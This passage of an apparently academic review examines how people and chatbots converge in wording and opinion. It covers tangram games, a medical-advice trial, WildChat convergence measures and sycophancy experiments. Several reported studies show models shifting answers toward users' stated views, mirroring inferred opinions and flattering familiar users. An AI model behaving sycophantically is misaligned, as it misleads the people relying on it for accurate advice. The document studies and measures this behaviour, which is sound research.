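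If the theory is right, training might supply the missing biases. Vaduguru and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, in simulated games with a listener model. At each point in a game, the speaker model wrote four descriptions of an image, and the listener model tried to identify the image from each. Training then favoured the shortest description that had worked over any that were longer or had failed. With human listeners, the trained model's descriptions of tangrams became 29% shorter over the game, while the listeners' success rose by 27%. The training had to reward both success and brevity. Models trained only for success wrote longer messages as the game went on, and models trained only for brevity left a simulated listener close to guessing.

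Before this training, the researchers had tuned the part of the model that processes images on people's descriptions of tangrams, because otherwise it couldn't tell the figures apart well enough to describe them. In Jones and colleagues' terms, they had given it some human biases. This suggests that developers can build much of what GPT-5 lacked into a model. But the trained model always described the figures while its human partners picked them, so the study doesn't show that the model would adopt a name that a person proposed, which is where GPT-5 fell short.

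### Separating adaptation from similarity

Pairs of GPT-5 copies shared more wording than human pairs did. The copies may have adapted to each other, or they may have used the same words anyway. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by re-pairing, which combines turns from people or models that never talked to each other. Healey and colleagues used this method to create artificial conversations.

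A similarity score means little until you know what strangers would have scored. In one real conversation, a speaker complains that Laura never gets off the phone. Healey and colleagues gave the reply, which is also about Laura and the phone, a score of 0.21 for grammar shared with the complaint. A question about what some people speak at home, asked by a stranger elsewhere in the collection, scored 0.38. Chat transcripts need the same kind of baseline, and *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) compares convergence in them with chance.

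Random turns would be too easy a comparison for a tangram game, because most would describe different figures. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, therefore matched them more carefully. They took a round from one pair and looked for a round from another pair about the same figure, at a similar point in the session, preferably with the same number of turns and the same outcome. They then put one player's words from the first round beside the other player's words from the second. Both players had described the figure before, but not to each other. The effect of having a particular partner is then a difference:

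partner-specific adaptation = shared wording in real pairs − shared wording in re-paired ones

Wang and colleagues applied this to recordings of 42 human pairs and to 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents playing an adapted version of the same game. People succeeded in 99.8% of rounds and GPT-5 in 95%. In the human pairs, about one turn in five contained wording that the partners shared. Shared wording was rare in the 21 re-paired human pairs, and 13 of them had none. For GPT-5, 97.9% of turns contained shared wording in real pairs and 98.2% in re-paired ones. By this measure, GPT-5 agents matched the wording of agents from other games as well as they matched that of their actual partners.

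However, the measure is poor at detecting small effects. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, and two descriptions of the same figure are almost certain to overlap at that length. A score that starts near 98% can't rise far, so it could hide some real adaptation. When Wang and colleagues instead counted how much shared wording accumulated over a session, real GPT-5 pairs scored slightly higher than re-paired ones in the middle of the session. GPT-5 also had fewer chances to adapt, because a session ended as soon as one agent gave away the target's label. Its pairs referred to each figure 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. But people had already begun to shorten their descriptions by the second mention, and GPT-5 had hardly done so.

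GPT-5 pairs could thus succeed at the task with little or no sign of conceptual pacts. A very long description works for almost any partner willing to read it. This good fit without much joint achievement counts against the constitutive claim, at least for tasks like this one.

It also complicates the finding that copies of GPT-5 form conventions. Jones and colleagues didn't compare their pairs with re-paired ones, so the large overlap in wording may mostly reflect the copies' similarity to each other. But similarity alone can't explain why accuracy rose from 56% to 99%. The copies must have used something from earlier rounds, even if another copy could have used it equally well.

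### The public and the same models on medical questions

Bean and colleagues' experiment has higher stakes than identifying tangrams and is closer to what people use chatbots for. It also provides the starkest contrast between a model alone and the same model with a user. The researchers wrote ten medical scenarios with the help of doctors. Three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and four others listed the possible conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as that of Britain's National Health Service.

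| | Relevant condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models during conversations with people | 66–73% mentioned one | not scored |
| People's final answers after using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| GPT-4o playing the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The table shows that relevant conditions were lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, partly because people left out details. People then omitted many of the correct suggestions from their answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

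People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using a model. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

Users were responsible for only some of what went wrong. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Because their messages were so similar, we can describe the opposite answers as a fault in the model with little reference to the user.

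This experiment is also the best evidence so far for the evidential claim. Bean and colleagues tried three ways of predicting the results with real people, and none worked well: giving the models the scenarios directly, scoring them on matching medical exam questions, and having GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people, and how often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. These tests would have badly misled a developer who relied on them. But the remedy is to test the model with real people, which someone who thinks alignment is a property of the model can also recommend.

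The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so its models are more than two years old. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will do better with real users or just widen the gap. Newer evidence is mostly indirect. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models on triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). They averaged 63.6% when they had to answer in exam style and 70.1% when they got messages written as a patient might write them. So the format of a test can change a model's score even when no patient is involved.

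Users with medical training may get much more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, in which those using a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The cases differed from Bean and colleagues', so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but medical students presumably know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to take seriously.

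Patients don't have to know this when they see a doctor, because the doctor asks. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague worry and a description a clinician can use. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted in 66 cases. Doctors have long been expected to close this gap, which suggests that a chatbot's developer could take on much of that work too.

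### What an hour with a stranger can't show

These experiments are all short, and the participants had no history with their partners. Jones and colleagues' pairs played 50 rounds, Zeng and colleagues' sessions took about an hour, and each person in the medical experiment worked through at most two scenarios. Someone who has used the same chatbot for a year may have learned what information to give it, and its memory feature may already have stored some of that information. The mixed pairs, which reached 70%, might have slowly improved with more practice or might already have been near their limit. Long use could also make results worse if people stop checking the answers.

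We also can't assume that a model will handle a year of interaction the way it handles an hour. Vaduguru and colleagues point out that in their games the model's context held the entire history, but that longer and more complex interactions might not fit.

A bigger limitation is that the experimenters decided in advance what counted as success. The target was a particular figure, or a condition on the doctors' list, and nothing the partners said could change it. These experiments therefore can't test the relational view's strongest case, in which a conversation changes what the user wants.

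*More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients as they sought care. Its daily diary covered what they had discussed with language models and with doctors, why they had consulted both and how the advice differed. The study also collected their transcripts. A diary can record how a patient's questions and expectations change. Unlike a tangram game, though, it can't hold either partner fixed, because the patients chose their own chatbots and had their own illnesses.

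## Word and style convergence measured in chat transcripts

In a tangram game, an experimenter decides what people and models talk about. To see whether people and models come to talk alike in ordinary use, researchers have studied chat logs, especially WildChat, the collection of conversations with OpenAI's models in which Shaikh and colleagues counted repairs. Counting shared words takes little effort, so these studies can cover thousands of conversations in several languages. But the logs don't record whether the chatbot's answers were good or what users did with them.

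### Measuring who moves toward whom

If Ben and a chatbot both keep saying "dose", either may have picked up the word from the other. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, used a measure that separates the two directions. Suppose speaker A writes a message and speaker B replies. For any feature, such as a particular noun or any word from a class like articles, the measure is:

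convergence of B toward A = *P*(reply has the feature, given that A's message had it) − *P*(reply has the feature)

The second term is B's overall rate. Without it, someone who puts "the" in every message would seem to be copying everybody.

In an invented example, users send a chatbot 100 messages and it replies to each one. The word "dose" appears in 40 of the messages, in 28 of the replies to those 40, and in 50 replies overall. The chatbot's convergence toward its users on this word is 28/40 − 50/100 = .70 − .50 = .20. A score of zero would mean that the chatbot used "dose" as often after a user said it as it did overall, and a negative score would mean that it used the word less often after a user said it. To measure users' convergence toward the chatbot, we pair each reply with the user's next message.

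Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee argue that an ordinary correlation would work less well because it treats two kinds of mismatch alike. A chatbot that doesn't pick up a word the user has used has failed to adapt, but it hasn't failed in the same way if it introduces a word after the user has typed only "What?"

The score also depends on how common the feature is in the messages being answered. With a little algebra, the formula becomes:

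convergence = (1 − *P*(message has it)) × (*P*(reply has it, given that the message did) − *P*(reply has it, given that the message didn't))

In the example, 22 of the other 60 replies contain "dose", or .37, so the score is again .60 × (.70 − .37) = .20. If all 100 messages had contained the word, the score would have been zero, no matter how often the chatbot repeated it.

### What the WildChat logs show

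In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, the computer scientist Terra Blevins applied this measure to up to 5,000 WildChat conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Blevins looked at nine classes of function words, such as articles, pronouns and negations, which people mostly choose without thinking, and at the 100 most frequent nouns in each collection. For most languages, the study included only nouns with at least one synonym, so that using the same noun as the other speaker was a choice.

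For comparison, Blevins scored two English collections of conversations between people. One contains short everyday dialogues for language learners, and the other contains technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

| Who is converging, in English | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT toward its user | .442 | .068 |
| User toward ChatGPT | .141 | .035 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .132 | .036 |
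| People asking for technical help | .104 | .022 |
| People giving technical help | .103 | .020 |

Users converged toward ChatGPT about as much as people converged toward each other. ChatGPT converged toward its users about twice as much as they converged toward it on function words and three times as much on nouns, which Blevins calls overconvergence. The model scored higher than its users in all eight languages. Its noun scores ranged from .360 in Turkish to .590 in Chinese, and users' scores from .107 to .144. The comparison with human conversation is available only for English.

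Among English function words, ChatGPT and its users differed most on negations such as "not", where ChatGPT scored .213 and its users .081. People in the two human collections hardly converged on negations. Scores mostly stayed about the same as conversations went on, though they rose in some languages and fell in others.

These results fit the model-level view fairly well, because ChatGPT's copying looks like a disposition it brings to conversations in every language. But the logs come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they don't show how much today's chatbots copy their users.

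### Why longer replies seem to converge more

ChatGPT also writes far more than people do in chat. The English WildChat conversations averaged about 2,560 tokens, compared with 130 for the everyday dialogues and 240 for the support chats, and Blevins reports no adjustment for this difference in length. A chatbot that writes five paragraphs about a missing file will almost certainly use the word "file", while a volunteer's answer of "yes, reinstall it" is too short to repeat anyone's nouns.

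Subtracting the overall rate doesn't fully solve the problem, because long messages tend to get long replies. Suppose half of all messages are long and half are short, and a preposition appears in 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones. Long messages always get long replies, 90% of which contain a preposition, and short messages always get short replies, 50% of which do. In this example, whether a reply contains a preposition depends only on its length. But 80% of the messages with a preposition are long, so 82% of the replies to them contain one (.80 × .90 + .20 × .50), compared with 70% of replies overall. The convergence score is therefore .12, which is higher than ChatGPT's average for function words.

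Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, showed that this happens in real conversations. They studied more than 50,000 turns from US Supreme Court hearings and more than 30,000 from discussions among Wikipedia editors. For each class of function word, they calculated how much its presence in one turn helped to predict its presence in the reply, then repeated the calculation with the length of the reply held constant. In the court hearings, the scores for articles, auxiliary verbs and impersonal pronouns fell to between about a seventh and a fifth of their original values. When judges replied to lawyers, five of the eight classes showed practically no effect.

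Lawyers had seemed to adapt to judges more than the reverse, and earlier researchers had taken such differences as a sign of social status. Most of the difference disappeared once Gao and colleagues accounted for turn length. Speakers still matched the length of each other's turns, and some style matching remained in at least one of the collections.

Length can also distort the comparison between a chatbot and its user. The covariance between messages and replies is the share of exchanges in which both contain a word, minus the share expected if they were unrelated. For "dose" it is .28 − (.40 × .50) = .08. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee point out that the convergence score equals this covariance divided by the share of messages that contain the word, so the score for "dose" is .08/.40 = .20.

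Suppose the covariance between the chatbot's replies and the user's next messages is also .08. "Dose" appears in half of the chatbot's replies, so the user's score is .08/.50 = .16. The user seems less responsive only because the chatbot uses the word more often. For a word in 10% of the user's messages and 40% of the chatbot's, equal covariances would make the chatbot's score four times the user's. Chatbots write much more than users, so many nouns probably appear in a larger share of chatbot turns. This difference in word frequency probably explains some of the threefold gap in the WildChat results, though it is hard to say how much.

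### The same replies with opposite results

A better comparison is what a person said at the same point in the same conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took existing dialogues and replaced one speaker's turns, from about the sixth turn onward, with turns written by language models. They tested eight Llama and Gemma models, each in a pretrained-only version and the developer's instruction-tuned version.

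In 79% of the comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the words in the preceding turn than the original speakers had, though in transcripts of radio interviews the models often reused fewer. Tuned versions generally converged less than pretrained ones and were often closer to people as a result, but they repeated more names and other proper nouns.

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) reanalysed the replies that the same sixteen versions had written for the everyday dialogues, this time measuring grammar, and at first found the reverse. A parser broke each sentence into rules, such as the rule that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Eberstadt checked what share of the rules in a human turn reappeared in the reply, at 1,901 points in the dialogues. Pretrained models reused between 14% and 17% of the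 rules, and tuned models between 19% and 26%. Every tuned model overlapped with the human turn more than the original human reply had, while the pretrained models were close to the human level.

But tuned models also used more distinct rules in their replies, which gave them more chances to match. When Eberstadt held the number of rules in the reply constant, tuned models went from having 56% higher odds of reusing a given rule than pretrained models to having 40% lower odds. The comparison with people also changed. All eight pretrained models now had about two to two and a half times the human odds of reusing a rule. Five of the tuned models exceeded people by smaller amounts, and Eberstadt could not distinguish the other three from people.

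The tuned models also shared more grammar rules with turns from unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that much of their overlap came from how many rules they used and had little to do with what the other person had just said.

Whether to adjust for reply length depends on the question. To find out how strongly a model tends to copy, we should compare replies of similar length. The unadjusted figure is more useful for measuring how much of their own language users see in replies, because users read the whole reply. The adjustment also isn't a controlled experiment, since the model determines the length of its own reply. These replies could be at most 40 tokens long, much shorter than most chatbot replies.

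### Does similarity fall as people keep talking?

Mitiaeva and Xiao found signs that chatbots and users drift apart in how they write. Their average similarity score combines vocabulary, small grammatical words, politeness markers and emotional tone. They compared 15,881 WildChat conversations with 10,784 conversations between people who had articles and other reading material to discuss. Similarity dropped early in both collections, then levelled off between people but kept falling between people and ChatGPT. They conclude that people settle into an equilibrium by adapting to each other, but that human-AI conversations don't reach one.

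Their more detailed results fit this contrast less neatly. For each speaker in each conversation, they measured whether similarity to the other speaker's previous turn rose or fell over time. They summarised these trends with a number between −1 and 1, which is more negative the more consistently declines outweigh increases.

| Speaker | Vocabulary | Polite markers | Small grammatical words |
|---|---|---|---|
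| ChatGPT | −.130 | −.041 | −.052 |
| ChatGPT's user | .016 | −.036 | .003 |
| First speaker in human pairs | −.057 | −.014 | −.014 |
| Second speaker in human pairs | −.259 | −.188 | .071 |

On this scale, similarity in vocabulary declined about twice as strongly for the second human speaker as for ChatGPT, and similarity in polite markers declined more than four times as strongly. So a persistent loss of similarity isn't unique to chatbots. The two human speakers also differ considerably from each other, although Mitiaeva and Xiao treat human pairs as a symmetrical baseline. A single trend for a whole conversation can't distinguish an early drop from a steady decline, so people's average similarity may still level off while ChatGPT's doesn't. But the evidence for a sharp difference between human-human and human-ChatGPT conversations is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

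Less similarity isn't necessarily a bad sign, either, since people often need to say something new, as Healey and colleagues argued.

### When hedging predicts less similarity

Mitiaeva and Xiao also tested which kinds of language predict how similar the next turn will be. Softening language, such as hedges, thanks and apologies, predicted more similarity between people (a coefficient of .303) but less when ChatGPT used it (−.470). Language about purity and degradation predicted less similarity between people (−.113) and more with ChatGPT (.160). Language that gives the other party some control, as in "Should I call someone for you?", predicted more similarity in both settings. Mitiaeva and Xiao suggest that some of the mechanisms that help people cooperate can have the opposite effect with a chatbot.

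The result about softening may have a simpler explanation, because the similarity score itself counts hedges, thanks and apologies. If ChatGPT apologises and hedges, and the user answers "make it shorter", the score for polite markers falls automatically. Two people who both hedge a lot can keep a high score. The reversal may therefore show little more than that users aren't as polite to a chatbot as it is to them.

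Mitiaeva and Xiao report that adjusting for turn length didn't reverse any of the predictors. But these are still correlations in existing logs, and nobody varied how much ChatGPT hedged to see how users would respond.

### How the measures can disagree

ChatGPT can score high on the directional measure throughout a conversation while its similarity to the user falls. The vocabulary part of Mitiaeva and Xiao's score is the same ratio of shared to total distinct words that Jones and colleagues used for tangram descriptions. Suppose Ben asks a question with 10 distinct words, and the chatbot's reply has 40, including 8 of his. Together they use 42 distinct words, so the score is 8/42, or .19. Later he asks another 10-word question and gets a reply with 200 distinct words, including all 10 of his, which scores 10/200, or .05. The chatbot has repeated more of Ben's words, but the score has fallen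 by almost three-quarters because the longer reply adds so many other words.

The directional measure doesn't penalise new words in this way. It takes the rate at which a word appears in the reply when Ben has just used it, and subtracts the chatbot's usual rate. The similarity score doesn't correct for how alike two unrelated turns would be. It is also an average, so a change in emotional tone can lower it even if the vocabulary stays the same.

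Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, divided each conversation into eight parts and tested whether the two speakers' sentences were closer in complexity in the last part than in the first. They found this convergence in conversations between people in English, German and Japanese. For example, people explaining a board game gradually used simpler sentences, closer to those of the people learning it. Conversations between people and language models showed no significant convergence on any of the four complexity measures taken separately, although a statistic that combined them did show a distinctive pattern.

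A chatbot that matched its user's style in its first reply and then stayed the same would show little convergence by this test, because there would be no gap left to close. It could still score high on the directional measure in every turn.

### Users' pronouns

Users may also change slowly. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) studied 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o from WildChat, each with at least five exchanges. They measured how similar the function words in each turn were to those in the other party's previous turn. They then subtracted the similarity to a random turn from another conversation, a baseline much like the one in the re-paired tangram games.

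GPT-4o's turns were more similar to its own user's turns than to a random user's by .068, and users' turns were more similar to their own chatbot's by .037. This is another sign, from a different method, that the model adapts more than the user, though message lengths were again very unequal, with a median of 18 tokens for users and 271 for GPT-4o. The model adapted almost at once, with a difference of .171 in its first reply and around .068 over the next ten turns.

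Users showed the opposite pattern, starting lower and gradually becoming more similar to the model. Of the ten classes of function words, only first-person singular pronouns such as "I" and second-person pronouns such as "you" clearly contributed to this trend. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may change how they present themselves as they talk to a chatbot.

However, people also said "I" less as telephone conversations went on. The decline was at least as steep as in the chatbot conversations, so it may happen whenever people settle into talking. On the telephone, both speakers say it less and the gap between them doesn't close. GPT-4o rarely uses "I" from the start, so users who would have said it less anyway end up sounding more like the model. The model may not have caused the change.

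This doesn't explain the trend in "you", but the overall effect was small, with similarity rising in only 50.2% of the conversations. Conversations about coding showed no such trend. It was clearest in a mixed group that included translation, role-play and casual chat.

The lack of a general trend over time in Blevins's results doesn't contradict this. Blevins measured how much users respond to the chatbot's wording in each turn, while Chen and colleagues measured whether the two parties' language was becoming more alike. A user who responds to the same degree in every turn can still gradually come to sound more like the chatbot.

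### What shared words can reveal

Two turns about ibuprofen will both tend to contain "ibuprofen", even if neither party is adapting to the other. Comparing them with random turns on other subjects can't remove this effect. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee tried a stricter test, comparing turns that were close together in the same conversation but not adjacent. Adjacent turns consistently converged more than these did, so the topic couldn't account for all of their convergence.

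In the scripts of 617 films, characters converged on all nine classes of function words, even though the characters don't exist and the scriptwriters gained no social benefit from the matching. The writers had presumably absorbed what conversation sounds like. Convergence in a transcript therefore doesn't require two parties who adapt to each other, so it is poor evidence for the constitutive claim that alignment is a state of the pair. A language model trained on a large amount of human conversation could learn the same pattern.

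Convergence can still help a developer compare two versions of a chatbot. The developer could give both the same conversations to continue, then check which one copies users' wording more in replies of similar length. If a new version copied much more, it would be worth reading some of its replies to find out why. The amount of copying alone couldn't identify sycophancy, since a chatbot can repeat nearly all of a user's words while telling them they are wrong. Finding out whether shared wording changes anyone's opinions would require measuring those opinions.

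Repetition also does not show that a conversation is becoming more efficient, so Zeng and colleagues considered both repeated words and description length in their basket experiment. Chat logs rarely allow even this check because users seldom describe the same thing repeatedly.

Researchers need to measure people's performance to learn whether convergence helps them. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had participants find an embassy on a map of an unfamiliar city. Some got directions from a friendly, encouraging chatbot, and others got the same route from a brief, businesslike one. People with the friendly chatbot were more satisfied and succeeded more often. Tone alone may not explain their success, because the friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when someone seemed confused and mentioned nearby landmarks.

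Users' language converged little overall toward that of either chatbot, apart from a few specific features. The chatbot's way of talking seems to have affected how well people did without making them talk much more like it. A third group, which followed a list of written directions instead of using a chatbot, found the embassy most often.

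## Experiments on opinion shifts between users and chatbots

Word counts can't show whether a user or a chatbot changed position during a conversation, so researchers ask for opinions before and after it.

Stance convergence occurs when one party's stance moves toward the other's. Suppose a user and a chatbot discuss whether a town should close its main street to cars, and each rates the idea from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for).

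| | User | Chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot moves | 70 to 68 | 40 to 66 | 30 to 2 |
| The user moves | 70 to 42 | stays at 40 | 30 to 2 |

The gap closes by 28 points in both conversations. In the first, the chatbot moves 26 points and the user moves 2. In the second, the user moves all 28. A study that reported only the gap would treat the two conversations as the same, although the first user's opinion barely changes and the second user now leans slightly against the closure.

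The user's shift can also outlast the chatbot's. The chatbot's weights haven't changed, so the next person who asks about the street will probably get an answer near 40 again. The user who moved to 42 may still hold that opinion at the next council election. A lasting shift isn't necessarily bad, since the chatbot may have pointed out that closing the street would cut off the bus to the hospital.

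### Who moves in a debate

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured the stances of both the person and the chatbot in 166 real conversations. Each participant debated GPT-4o on an everyday controversy, such as whether high schools should require community service. GPT-4o had instructions to argue against the participant's view. Participants rated their agreement before and after at least ten minutes of debate. To get the chatbot's final stance, the researchers gave GPT-4o the conversation and had it rate the topic too.

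In the half of the conversations where the chatbot had no personal information about the participant, the average gap between their ratings fell from 3.46 to 1.71 on a five-point scale. The chatbot's rating changed by 1.19 points on average and the person's by 0.87. But people in a control group, who only read a statement opposing their view, changed by 0.75, which was not significantly different. The chatbot's rating changed more than the person's in 45 of these 84 conversations, and the person's changed more in 23.

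This result looks much like the invented case in which the chatbot moves, but it is weaker evidence that people kept their views. The measure ignores direction, so someone who became more committed to their original view counts the same as someone who moved toward the chatbot's. The estimated effect of talking to the chatbot rather than reading the statement was 0.12 points (standard error 0.17), with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the true effect could be fairly large.

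It is also unclear whether the chatbot gave in. The researchers had assigned it a strong position, and on average it moved toward neutral without changing sides, so it may partly have returned to what it would have written without the instruction. Good reasons don't seem to explain all the shifts, since the chatbot shifted after 41% of the messages that used logical argument and 40% of those that appealed to emotion or told a personal story.

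### Telling a change of mind from capitulation

Researchers can test whether a chatbot gave in or responded to good reasons by holding the evidence fixed and reversing the user's stated view. Suppose Ben tells the chatbot about his knee and his warfarin in two separate chats. In one he says he is sure ibuprofen is safe for him, and in the other he says he is sure it isn't. The chatbot should warn him both times, because the medical facts are the same.

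The same method works on a scale:

effect of the stated view = rating when the user is for − rating when the user is against, with the same evidence

In the street example, suppose the user who favored the closure gave three reasons. The researchers would run the conversation again with the same three reasons, but with a user who mentions opposing the closure. If the chatbot ends at 66 again, the reasons moved it. If it ends at 20, the user's view accounts for a difference of 46 points.

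A chatbot that never changed its answers would pass this test, so researchers also need to keep the user's view fixed and change the evidence. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) includes both tests in a benchmark for sycophancy. In one example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should keep replying that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent if the team lead only insists, but it should change its view if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to it. The paper points out that some earlier tests counted any changed answer as sycophancy, which penalises a model for responding to new evidence. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes "position collapse" from persuasion by argument.

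The reversal test is limited because a person's view can be evidence. If a pharmacist tells a chatbot she is sure a dose is safe, the chatbot has more reason to reconsider than if Ben says so. Pulipaka and colleagues allow for this but add that being a team lead doesn't by itself make someone right about a colleague's motives. The test is therefore most useful when the user's opinion carries little information about the answer.

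Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian science news agency, describes a study in which every model shifted its political answers toward the user's stated stance. Llama 3.1 8B shifted least, while Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano shifted most. Their answers left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view, but they weren't false.

### What a model does with two weeks of history

Most tests of sycophancy give the model a message from a user it has no history with. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students at American colleges, who sent 90 queries each on average. They then had five models give personal advice with and without this history, supplied either as a student's whole conversation or as a memory profile, a summary of the user like those that chatbot products store. Another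 language model judged how agreeable the advice was, using an earlier test that checks whether a reply suggests that the person asking did anything wrong.

With memory profiles, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's agreement didn't change significantly with a profile but rose by 25% with the full conversation. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change with either.

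Some of the increase in agreeableness had nothing to do with the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, when the history was synthetic. Like the re-paired turns in the tangram games, these histories provide a baseline for how a model would behave with any user.

The students also rated how well political explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, the only models in this part of the study, reflected their own views. The history made a model mirror a student's views more only if the model could infer those views from it. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students, and Claude for 45%. In those cases, mirroring increased by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A test that reverses the user's stated view could miss this kind of sycophancy, because the user may never have stated a view.

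Jain and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may depend on the interaction rather than being a fixed property of the model. Their results support the evidential claim well, since a developer who tested Gemini without any history would have underestimated how much it agrees with people it has information about. But the five models responded very differently to the same students' histories. We'd expect this if some models have a disposition to flatter familiar users, which shows only when they are talking to one. A developer could compare models on this disposition by giving them all the same histories.

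### Advisers and debating partners

The effect of personal information also seems to depend on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented user profiles with details such as age, education and personality. They scored warmth, such as whether a reply validated the user's feelings, separately from independence, such as whether the model accepted the user's framing of a problem or gave up its own position.

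The profiles generally made models warmer. When users wanted personal advice, the profiles also made models more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem. In debates, where the model was more like a peer, the profiles made it more open to the user's position. So a warmer reply isn't always more compliant, and a benchmark that treats sympathy as a sign of sycophancy could give a lower score to a model that kindly tells a user they are wrong.

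In a longer test, one copy of the model Qwen3 defended a position for ten rounds against a second copy that kept disagreeing. The defender abandoned its position significantly more often when the challenger's rebuttals drew heavily on made-up personal experience. It's unclear whether the defender capitulated, because the stories changed the evidence it had, and a story about what happened to someone can be a reason to change one's mind. The test also involved no human participants.

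Kelley and Riedl's results also differ from those of Jain and colleagues on tests based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made most models more agreeable. In Kelley and Riedl's experiment, profiles made replies warmer but did not change how much responsibility the model placed on the user. Jain and colleagues' profiles summarized real conversations, which may indicate what a user would like to hear better than the random sets of traits Kelley and Riedl used. But the two studies also tested different models, which could explain the difference instead.

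### Sycophantic advice and people's decisions

If chatbots lean toward their users, people who ask them for advice might end up with more extreme versions of what they already thought. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 decisions that economists and other social scientists often study, such as how to invest some money or how much of it to give to a stranger. Each person faced ten of the decisions and began by indicating which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one with instructions to be more sycophantic. For each decision, the researchers calculated:

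divergence = average choice of people leaning toward more − average choice of people leaning toward less

Suppose people who lean toward generosity give the stranger $6 on average and people who lean the other way give $2. The divergence is $4, and flattery should increase it by encouraging each group's leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who used it diverged 0.22 standard deviations less than people who decided without a chatbot. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to increase divergence.

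People seem to have learned from the chatbot's replies. It made their answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and the two groups came closer together when it gave more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect some flattery and allow for it. Extra sycophancy weakened the convergence, but didn't leave the groups further apart than if they had decided without a chatbot. People also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

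This narrowing shows that a chatbot can lean toward a user's view while the user moves away from that view in the same conversation. Sycophancy scores are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people go on to do. Because the narrowing happened between two groups of users, it doesn't show that either group adopted the chatbot's opinion.

The experiment used decisions that had just been explained to participants, and people may be less willing to reconsider political or moral opinions they have held for years. The chatbot was fairly typical, though. Conlon and Schwardmann ran what amounts to a large reversal test by sending 102 other models from 17 companies the same opening messages, one for each leaning on each task. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy showed no upward trend over time.

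### Persuasion with and without an assigned position

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, a subject on which many people already have firm views. Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a fourth only recorded their own thoughts. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far, and for another, that it hadn't gone far enough. For the third, they assigned it no position. None of the instructions mentioned persuading anyone.

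People's opinions shifted toward whichever position the model maintained, and they shifted further when the model maintained that feminism hadn't gone far enough. They also shifted in that direction when the model had no assigned position, which is easiest to explain as the effect of a leaning the model already had. This is evidence that alignment is a property of the model, because the leaning affected the opinions of people who started out with quite different ones.

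An AI judge labelled each conversation as sycophantic or not, and nearly all were labelled sycophantic. Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, though sycophancy did affect how people experienced the conversation. This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on opinions, because there were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. Still, the overall shift in opinion shows that a sycophantic chatbot can move people toward its own leaning rather than theirs.

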